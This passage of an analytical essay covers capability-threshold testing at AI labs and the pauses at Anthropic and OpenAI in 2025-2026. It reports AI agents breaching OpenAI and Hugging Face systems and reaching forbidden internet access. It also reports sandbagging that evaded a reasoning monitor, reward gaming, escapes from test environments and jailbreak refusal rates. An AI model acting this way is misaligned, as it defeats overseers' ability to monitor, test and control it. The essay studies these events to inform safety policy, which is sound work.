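1. Choose a proxy, a task that is safe to set but needs much the same skills as the dangerous one.
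2. Elicit the model's ability, by giving it the tools, prompts and extra training that a determined user might give it.
3. Compare the result with a human baseline or with a control group that works without the model.
4. Allow a safety margin, so that the alarm goes off before the model reaches the threshold.
5. Judge whether all the evidence together means that the model has crossed.

Suppose a model crosses the threshold if it significantly helps science graduates make a known pathogen. The company uses a harmless laboratory procedure as a proxy. It gives half of a group of volunteers a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, and the other half only the internet. The company decides that doubling the success rate would count as significant help, and sets its alarm level lower, at a 50% increase. If 20% of the control group and 32% of the model's users succeed, the increase is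 60%. That is above the alarm level, so someone has to decide whether the model or chance caused the difference.

What a company can conclude from a proxy test depends on whether the test is easier or harder than the real task. Exam questions about laboratory methods are easier than laboratory work, so a model that fails them probably can't guide anyone through an experiment, but a model that passes may not be able to either. If the proxy is harder than the real task, passing is strong evidence of danger, but failing is only weak evidence of safety.

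### Ruling an ability in and ruling it out

One success can show that a model has an ability. If a model breaks into a well-protected test network once, and the testers have checked that it wasn't repeating a published solution, the only remaining question is how often it can do so. Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder. It may have failed because of a bad prompt, a missing tool or too little time, and a more patient user might fix all three. Models may also behave differently when tested.

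Even with perfect elicitation, a run of failures proves less than most people expect. Suppose a model fails 20 independent attempts at a task. If its true success rate is p, the chance of 20 failures in a row is (1 − p)²⁰. The highest rate that the result still allows, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

The model could therefore succeed about 14% of the time, or one time in seven, and still have failed every attempt in the test.

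| Attempts, all failed | Highest true success rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

A 14% success rate is enough for an attacker who can retry. The chance of at least one success is 53% after five attempts and 95% after 20. However many failures the testers see, they can't exclude a 95% chance that an attacker who tries equally often will succeed at least once. Retries matter most in hacking, where an attempt may cost a few dollars and the attacker can see at once whether it worked. A low success rate is much more reassuring if each attempt takes months of laboratory work.

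The formula also assumes that the attempts are independent. If all 20 failed because the testers forgot to install a piece of software, the 20 failures provide only as much evidence as one.

Companies could draw opposite conclusions from the same 20 failures, depending on how they word their thresholds. A company that acts only when a model has shown an ability would conclude that this model is below the threshold, but one that acts when it can't rule the ability out might have to treat the model as if it had crossed.

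### Trials with and without a model

Researchers call the difference a model makes to what people can do "uplift". In the most careful study of uplift for beginners in biology, the nonprofit research group Active Site ran a randomised trial in a real laboratory from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, attempted five tasks that together modelled the work of building a virus from genetic material. One group could use AI models, and the other could use only the internet.

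Four of the 77 people with AI completed the workflow (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better on four of the five separate tasks. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of the other group, though chance could explain that gap. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.6.

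The trial didn't show that the models were dangerous, but it had only nine completions in total, so the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about −9 to +6 percentage points. The models could have nearly doubled the completion rate without the trial detecting it. A company would need a far larger trial, or an easier procedure that more people finish, to rule out an effect that large.

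A trial that used a different proxy had much more worrying results. Anthropic reported it in the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 (a system card is the document a company publishes about a model's tests and safeguards). Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Plans written with the internet alone scored 25% on average, while those written with the model scored 63%, about 2.5 times as high. The results of both trials may be right, because writing a good plan takes mostly knowledge, while laboratory work also takes hands-on skill, which a chatbot is worse at teaching. But a company that ran only one of the trials would view its model very differently depending on which one it ran.

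Trials with people are also slow. If a trial takes a summer to run and several more months to analyse, the developer will usually have replaced the tested model by the time the results are ready. Cotra (2026) points out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

Researchers can get a faster answer by comparing two models on a single task. METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) gave participants eight hours of active working time to speed up a program that fine-tunes a model, and randomly assigned them to use Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Nobody worked without AI, so the study measures the newer model's gain over the older one, not the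 total effect of AI. A company that relied on this design alone would again be measuring against a moving baseline.

### METR's time horizon

A company can also have the model do tasks alone and compare its results with those of people who did the same tasks earlier. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% horizon as the time a human expert takes to do tasks at which the model should succeed half the time.

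METR first times skilled people on a large set of software tasks, then runs each model about eight times on each task. It then fits a curve that predicts success from the logarithm of the human time, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* explains. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and b is 1, the model should succeed on 80% of three-hour tasks, 50% of 12-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. A 12-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model runs for 12 hours, since it may finish in a few minutes. Nor does it apply to 12-hour tasks in law or plumbing, because the tasks are all software work.

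In early 2026, METR estimated a time horizon of about five hours for Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could do nearly every task in the test. Cotra, who works at METR, adds that the test has few very long tasks and that many of the estimates of how long those tasks take humans are guesses. METR (2026) had already said in January that it was working to raise the ceiling of its measurements.

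METR's November update adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Progress on tasks with automatically checkable answers is still exponential, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models did worse on tasks that need judgement. METR asked them to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, although the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, have moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above" it within a year. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Choosing what to test and telling good arguments from bad ones are a large part of research, so a time horizon measured on coding is weaker evidence about automating research than it seems.

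Two recent studies examined how far time horizons can be trusted. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated them for 26 AIs on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, looked at errors in the human times. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the normal difference between people would change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

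These results help forecasters, who mainly need the trend, but a company applying a threshold needs to know the level. If a company decided to act at a measured horizon of 40 hours, an error by a factor of 2.3 could put the true figure anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original plot, and at that pace a factor of 2.3 equals almost five months of progress. A company that tests every six months should expect its next model to have 2.8 times the horizon of the last one, so as a rough safety margin, it should set its alarm at about a third of the level it is worried about.

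The relationship between horizons and real work is also unclear. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared extrapolations of METR's measure with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam concludes that the benchmark makes AI look much more capable than it is. This is a strong argument against using the raw number to predict how much work AI will take over. It is weaker as reassurance about danger, because some attacks, such as searching a program for flaws, resemble METR's tidy tasks more than an ordinary day at a company.

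### The model and the software around it

A test always measures a model together with its harness, the software that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness can affect a score. The test consists of unfamiliar two-dimensional games with no instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal.

ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran Astra in two harnesses. The standard harness is the same for every company's models, and the model carries forward only the notes that it chooses to write. The other harness uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories instead of losing them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives best scores of 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the other.

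| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Harness that keeps reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

In the standard harness, the score falls steeply as the model spends less effort on reasoning, while in the other harness effort makes almost no difference. Someone who had tested Astra only at low effort in the standard harness would have reported 17.5% for a model that could reach 98%. The low score also cost more to obtain, about $38,000 against $21,000 for the high one.

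OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 13.3% on the public version of the games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) traces the low score to two features of the harness. It threw away the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also deleted the oldest messages once the record grew too long. Changing both settings raised the score to 38.3% and cut output to a sixth. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

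The standard harness is fairer for comparing companies' models because everyone gets the same one. To rule out a dangerous ability, the evaluator instead needs the strongest harness that an attacker, or the company's own staff, could plausibly use. OpenAI had an obvious reason to look for settings that raised its score on a famous public test. A company has less reason to look for them when testing for a dangerous ability, because a higher score can delay a release. Outsiders would also have trouble noticing if the company stopped looking early.

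A company's decision can also become outdated even if the model doesn't change. If someone builds a better harness six months after release, a model that couldn't complete the company's hacking tests might now be able to. This would be harder to deal with if the model were open, since the company couldn't withdraw it.

### Capability indices

A company could track a single measure of general ability and act when it gets high enough, instead of testing each danger separately. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the obvious candidate. Its statistical model assigns each benchmark a difficulty and each AI an ability, and predicts a higher score the further the ability exceeds the difficulty. This lets Epoch compare two AIs that were never tested on the same benchmark, much as chess ratings can compare players who have never met. In November 2026, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index, five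 points above GPT-6 Astra.

A score of 174 on the index doesn't correspond to any particular job or attack. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard that Epoch sets for its employees. Epoch also cautions that the recent acceleration in its measures is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers and labs have deliberately pushed for improvement.

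An index is better suited to deciding when to run the specific tests. A company could commit to a full round of biological and cyber testing whenever its newest model gained, say, five points on the index. It would then matter little that the index doesn't measure knowledge of pathogens.

### Perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a measure that doesn't depend on tasks at all. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that developers should compare their models by perplexity, as part of a wider call for limits that labs would share. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. For a text of N tokens,

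perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next.

Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gave them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Their product is 1/64. The fourth root of 1/64 is about 0.35, and the perplexity is one divided by that root, or about 2.83. The model's predictions were about as good as if it had been choosing among 2.83 equally likely tokens each time. Researchers often quote the natural logarithm of perplexity instead, which here is about 1.04.

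*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. OpenAI measured this on code kept out of the training data, according to *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026). If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models gave the correct token rose from 37% to about 45%.

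That looks like a small improvement given how far GPT-3.5 is from a model that helps solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki argues for the measure on the grounds that intelligence comes from prediction and most other methods only put it to use. Perplexity also avoids several of the problems with tasks. It takes little compute to measure and doesn't depend on a harness. Developers can follow it during training, long before the model becomes a product. Unlike a limit on training compute, it would also reflect progress from better methods, which let a lab get a stronger model out of the same chips.

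The main weakness of a threshold based on perplexity is that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would have counted as equally dangerous under it. In OpenAI's own figures, the two models scored about the same, although GPT-4 is almost three years older, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Nearly all of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training, which turned its models into reasoners and agents.

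A score for predicting text is also an average, and dangerous knowledge may be a tiny part of the text. If one token in a million concerned methods for making pathogens, learning to predict those tokens perfectly would improve a model's average by about a millionth. Nobody has a theory that connects scores to abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, observes that no one predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's graph. A company could therefore predict its next model's score exactly without knowing what the model will be able to do.

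Labs are also hard to compare because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one lab's model treats "unfathomable" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/8, while another's splits it into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2. Both models gave the whole word a probability of 1/8, but the first has a perplexity of 8 on it and the second has a perplexity of 2. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a simple comparison would put Anthropic's models much closer to any limit. This is easy to fix by dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens, since the number of characters is the same for both labs. Agreeing on which text to use is harder, because a lab that trains mostly on code will do better on code, and any text known in advance may end up in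 someone's training data.

Labs usually want to score well on benchmarks, but a lab close to a limit would want to score worse. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a lab could worsen its score by raising its model's perplexity, while barely harming the abilities it cares about. Davidmanheim agrees that deliberate sabotage would be easy, but thinks most other measures are even easier to game. Perplexity seems useful as an early sign that the next model will be a big step up, but poor as a measure of any particular danger.

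### When the tests are too easy

A test is saturated when models score at or near the maximum, and it can then no longer rule out greater capability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. This shows that Astra can do everything in the test, but not how much more it can do. Harder tests take time to build. A task that would take an expert three months needs a human baseline, and few organisations will pay several experts to spend that long on a task whose answer is already known.

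When a model saturates the automated tests, companies rely more on the opinions of their staff. In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which was then its threshold for AI research. The model had saturated most of the company's automated tests, and the system card said they no longer provided useful evidence for ruling the ability out. Anthropic concluded, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that the model hadn't crossed the threshold. None of them thought that three months of work on its tools and harness could turn the model into a drop-in replacement for a junior researcher.

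This evidence is weak. Under the formula for ruling out an ability, none out of 16 would be compatible with about 17% of all staff believing that the model could do it, even if the 16 had been a random sample. A larger sample would lower that figure but wouldn't show that the majority was right. Staff have used the model every day on real work, so they know things that no benchmark measures. They also own shares in the company and may like their jobs, and both could affect how they see a question about being replaced. METR's criticisms of the staff survey in the company's risk report that month would be easy to act on, and asking people outside the company would also help.

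By September, part of the evidence came from outside Anthropic. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 includes a preliminary evaluation by METR (2026), which had access to the model for ten business days and tested it on five tasks. One task was to train a small language model as fast as possible on a limited budget, and another tested how well the model could assess conceptual arguments. METR asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. These questions bear more directly on the danger than whether a model could replace a junior employee.

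METR did the work unpaid and drafted the summary, which Anthropic could edit before METR approved the final version. METR said it wasn't checking whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, so Anthropic still had to decide that itself. Ten days with a model can show how well it does on five tasks, but its effect on a whole company's research depends on how people there use it. METR's fuller assessment in November also drew on interviews and internal records.

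## What companies did when thresholds were reached

Between May 2025 and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI repeatedly strengthened safeguards or held back training. Of the six decisions below, two followed mainly from a threshold in the company's framework. Most of the others followed from incidents and the company's own judgement. In every case, the company assessed the evidence itself and chose how to respond.

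| Date | Company | What changed | Threshold involved | How long | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Stronger safeguards for a new model | Biological weapons, not ruled out | Still in place | Threshold |
| July 2026 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning stopped on newest models | None newly reached | Two weeks | Incident |
| July–August 2026 | OpenAI | Largest planned training run held back | Critical cyber capability, in part | Until 28 August | Incident and threshold |
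| August 2026 | OpenAI | Astra work paused unless it met stricter controls | Critical cyber capability, not ruled out | 27 days to release | Threshold |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments paused | None | Several weeks | Incidents |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Training of next model delayed | None cited | At least six weeks | Judgement |

### A biological threshold that Anthropic could not rule out

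On 22 May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which it was using for the first time. The threshold for these protections was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training with biological and similar weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability for every earlier model but could not rule it out for Opus 4, partly because the model had helped people write much better plans in the two-day trial on acquiring a biological weapon. The company had not established that Opus 4 had reached the threshold, and it called the step precautionary.

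Anthropic added filters against a narrow range of dangerous requests and tightened security around the model's weights. Under its policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer were responsible for that decision. The protections had no end date and are still in place.

This is the clearest case of a threshold changing what a company did. No incident had forced the change, and Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released on the same day, kept the older and lighter protections. When Anthropic replaced the policy in February 2026, it said it had wanted the policy to act as "an internal forcing function", and here the policy seems to have done so. But the safeguards also allowed the release to go ahead, so following the rule was much less burdensome than halting the release would have been.

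### The July incident at OpenAI

OpenAI's first pause of summer 2026 followed a security incident, not a new capability rating. In July, agents in its internal cybersecurity tests compromised parts of the company's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 20 July the company shut down a service used for training and later restored it with restrictions, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. It stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release. It also quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible and moved staff to security and alignment.

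Warning signs had been appearing for almost two months. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related outage on 5 July did not grasp the significance of those messages. Their teams repaired the damaged service, the cybersecurity tests resumed, and agents were inside Hugging Face's systems within a week.

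OpenAI's framework already covered this danger. It calls for misalignment safeguards once a model is High in cybersecurity, and OpenAI had been treating models as High since February. The internal model behind most of the activity was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had a High rating. The weakness was less in the threshold than in the action it was meant to trigger, because OpenAI had not extended its chain-of-thought monitors to the tests in question. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

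OpenAI has since added a trigger based on what models do, regardless of their capabilities. If its monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is much closer to a standing order than most capability thresholds are, because it specifies a warning sign, an action and a deadline. The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. The trigger also applies only once a model has begun to misbehave, so OpenAI still needs thresholds that apply earlier.

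### Astra and the Critical threshold

On the night of 6 August, OpenAI concluded from a few days of internal tests and expert opinion that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Astra had taken no part in the July incident. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security controls and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

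OpenAI slowed work on Astra but did not fully stop it, although the framework says to "halt further development" of a Critical model. Some training and testing already met the new requirements and continued, while a large share of the work waited until engineers had moved it to more secure systems. OpenAI could argue that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating, and that the work that continued already had the protections the rule was meant to secure. A strict reader could reply that exempting approved work turns the halt into a set of conditions for continuing development.

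OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run, which was for future versions of Astra, on hold longer than the rest. It restarted the run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

It is hard to say how much of this delay the threshold caused. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident specifically. But OpenAI's September post on Astra ties the two-week pause directly to that incident. Most likely, the incident stopped the training and the Critical finding made it harder to restart. The threshold's effect is clearer in the work on Astra itself. OpenAI changed how it treated the model within a day of reaching its conclusion on 6 August, and Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*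 (2026) describes the slowdown as required by the framework.

### How OpenAI settled the question

By 1 September, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model two days later, sets out the evidence.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public benchmark, was weak evidence of its ability because the test uses old software flaws that the model may have seen in training. In one task, it failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then used a different one it had memorized. OpenAI therefore built a version from 20 serious flaws that became public only after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra did far better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

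Experts then had the model attack a well-protected browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. OpenAI took the more cautious reading of its threshold, which refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems". A company that wanted to avoid the rating could have argued that two systems are not many.

OpenAI gave Astra lower ratings in other areas. It rated the model High in biology as a precaution, after Astra passed the company's alarm level on three of four tests of laboratory knowledge. OpenAI decided against a Critical rating because Astra fell short on all four of the company's newer tests of biological design. The company calls the pass marks for these newer tests preliminary, and three of the marks draw on a survey of 14 outside experts.

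A low score is also weaker evidence of inability for Astra than it was for earlier models. When researchers told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide it, a monitor reading its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that underperformed in secret. This does not mean that Astra held back on the biology tests, where nobody had told it to, but a company that uses low scores to rule out an ability needs a way to check that the model was not underperforming on purpose.

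Astra did not reach High in AI self-improvement, although OpenAI's agents were by then working more hours than its researchers. Both can be true, because many hours of agent work may be worth less than the time of the capable assistant that High requires. Still, another company could have chosen the higher rating based on the same figures.

### Release after 27 days

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after announcing that it could not rule out a Critical rating. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision under the framework, as Mink notes in *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*. The company judged that its safeguards now sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm. It limited the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers at first, and added monitoring for external users.

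The evidence for the safeguards was good but incomplete. In tests using requests for forbidden cyber assistance that were designed to get around its training, Astra refused 91.5%, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If attempts were independent, someone who tried ten such requests would still have a 59% chance of getting at least one past Astra (1 − 0.915¹⁰), so OpenAI could not rely on refusals alone. The overall risk is lower because that person would also have to get past the company's separate filters.

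OpenAI also built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that had led to the July incident, adding decoy targets to detect cheating. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without its usual safeguards, went after the decoys in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that seeing no failures does not prove a model is reliable in other settings. In the same document, OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra's better behaviour in tests is reassuring, but OpenAI is now less able to check whether that behaviour continues.

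### Where the computing power went

The restrictions on Astra barely reduced OpenAI's total computing. The Next Web reports that in the week after 7 August, the company cut the chips allocated to Astra-class models by 59.2% and increased those allocated to other models by 17.2%. The increase made up for about 85% of the cut.

These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the computing power in the analysis, or roughly 25 of every 100 chips, with the other 75 used for other models. A week later, about 10 were used for Astra and 87 for other models, so the total had fallen by only two or three.

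If the aim was to keep a model with very strong hacking abilities out of insecure systems, the restriction worked, because that model was running much less. It would be a poor way to slow a whole company, because researchers who can't train one model can use the chips to test ideas on another, and the results may improve the restricted model once work on it resumes. OpenAI presents the shift as evidence that computing power stays valuable and can be put to other uses. A rule meant to slow AI progress would have to limit total computing power or the kinds of research people do with it.

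### Anthropic's August report and its own pause

On 14 August, while OpenAI's largest run was on hold, Anthropic published a 186-page risk report. It concluded that Anthropic's most capable models would not require a pause if the company followed the safeguards in the report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also disclosed a system, "Model 2", that was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time. Staff used Model 2 heavily, and the company had no plans to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

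The AI research threshold was the closest to being crossed. Anthropic thought AI had accelerated the company's progress but had not yet doubled it. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an Anthropic test that measures what share of past problems at the company a model can correctly diagnose. Model 2 scored 62.8%, and Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%. The test is a rough guide at best, since Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, less than the 54.8% of the earlier Mythos Preview. Anthropic said it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than it had been in previous reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements.

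Mowshowitz agreed that Claude could not yet replace the company's researchers, but he found several of the arguments about misalignment weak and would have been inclined to call that risk "medium". He pointed out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review of the report but didn't. Three months later, METR estimated that progress had roughly doubled, which suggests that Anthropic was close to the threshold. The estimate doesn't show that the August conclusion was wrong, because the report covered events only up to mid-July.

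The difference between OpenAI's pause and Anthropic's decision to carry on was smaller than commentators suggested at the time. On 31 August, Anthropic disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It had also stopped outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and, briefly, its own tests. Given those dates, at least some of the training was almost certainly on hold when Anthropic published its report.

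Anthropic paused the training because Claude models had repeatedly taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. It had discovered the first of these incidents after OpenAI's disclosure led it to check its own records. It used the pause to build a system that blocks attempts to escape a test environment and alerts a person. By the end of August most of the training had resumed, but staff still had to review some environments.

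No capability threshold played a visible part in this. The risk report addressed whether Anthropic's policy required a pause, while the engineers were dealing with training environments they no longer trusted. A company can have good reason to stop some of its work even when its policy doesn't require a pause. The policy's threshold for misalignment in high-stakes settings mainly requires the company to assess and report the risk, which it had done.

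Anthropic had made similar decisions earlier in the year without an outside incident prompting them. In February it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after the model began addressing an imaginary "reviewer" and gaming a reward for honesty. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month because staff were producing them faster than they could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as impossible tasks and rewards that a model could earn by cheating. These were ordinary engineering decisions based on evidence about a particular training process, and they may have prevented worse behaviour later.

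### Pressure from staff and investors

More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter that summer, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow frontier development if necessary. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that some people in the industry saw the two companies' pauses as a direct result of the letter.

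The letter can't have prompted OpenAI's first steps. It was a response to the recent incidents, and OpenAI had begun shutting systems down on 20 July, the day before it publicly admitted its part in the Hugging Face break-in. The letter may have affected how long the pauses lasted and how openly the companies described them. Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave them reasons to look careful and to avoid falling behind. OpenAI had also lost several senior safety staff. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without a pause.

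Outsiders would find it difficult to separate these motives, and a company may not be able to do so either. The incidents are the best explanation because they came first and the repairs match what went wrong. Public pressure would explain an announcement equally well, but would not by itself explain why engineers spent weeks isolating particular systems.

### A delay without an incident

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment. Amodei said that no incident, and no credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz,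 2026) reported that Anthropic would postpone the training further if needed.

Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of security and alignment than it then met, and it delayed starting so that it could meet that standard. This resembles a threshold because the company would not start until it met a condition. But Anthropic set the condition itself shortly before applying it, and outsiders can't tell exactly what would satisfy it. People may have had METR's finding in mind. Even if that finding meant that Anthropic had crossed its research threshold, the policy would not necessarily have required a delay, and Amodei presented this one as a free choice. The announcement also came less than two weeks after the company's stock market debut, when a delay could worry investors.

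Amodei calls the six-week delay in pretraining "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Using its model, the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low.

The two claims are about different things, the release date of a model and the development of dangerous capabilities. A company that starts training six weeks late may release its next model about six weeks late, which matters a great deal to customers. Dangerous capabilities depend on the whole research effort, and Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff can keep improving their methods while they wait and use the improvements when training begins. OpenAI's experience with Astra makes a small effect on dangerous capabilities more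 plausible, since OpenAI moved most of the chips it took from one model straight to others.

Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before using each new frontier model in research on making models more capable. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this wait throughout the period of rapid automation, it would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A short wait can achieve more than a longer delay to pretraining because it applies to every new model and directly interrupts the use of AI to speed up AI research.

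Counting days of delay may undervalue the decision, however. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the next model will be safer even if it arrives only days later than it would have. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, made a similar point about OpenAI's pause in August. In her view, pacing is about labs giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, which no fixed length of delay can guarantee. The benefit then depends on how Anthropic uses the time, and so far nobody outside the company has measured that benefit.

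### Rules that companies write and revise

Critics object that the companies judge themselves and rewrite the rules as they approach the thresholds. Anthropic replaced its original commitment to pause, which GovAI describes, when its tests could no longer clearly show that its models were below some of the thresholds. It had also narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in the month it first had to meet that standard. Eleven days after OpenAI found that Astra might be Critical, it announced that it would revise its framework.

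Mowshowitz no longer takes such policies literally. If a model technically crosses a threshold but seems harmless, he expects the company to change the threshold or find another way around it. He accepts that rules sometimes need loosening, since nobody would dare write a strict rule that could never change. But he wants a much higher bar for changing a rule while a decision depends on it, because people in a hurry to release a model will find reasons to change it.

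Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, called the summer's pauses "a good first step" but told Nolan that the industry needs predictable, verifiable pacing rather than "ad hoc decisions to slow down". Rivals and regulators can't plan around a pause that a company starts, defines and ends at its own discretion.

Companies have also had trouble with simpler rules. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos* argues that the company missed a deadline in its own policy. The version then in force required Anthropic to publish, within 30 days of some internal uses of a new model, a discussion of how the model affected the company's earlier risk reports. The rule leaves some room for argument about which uses count. No outside body was responsible for deciding whether Anthropic had met the deadline, although that is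 far easier to judge than whether a model can replace a rare weapons specialist.

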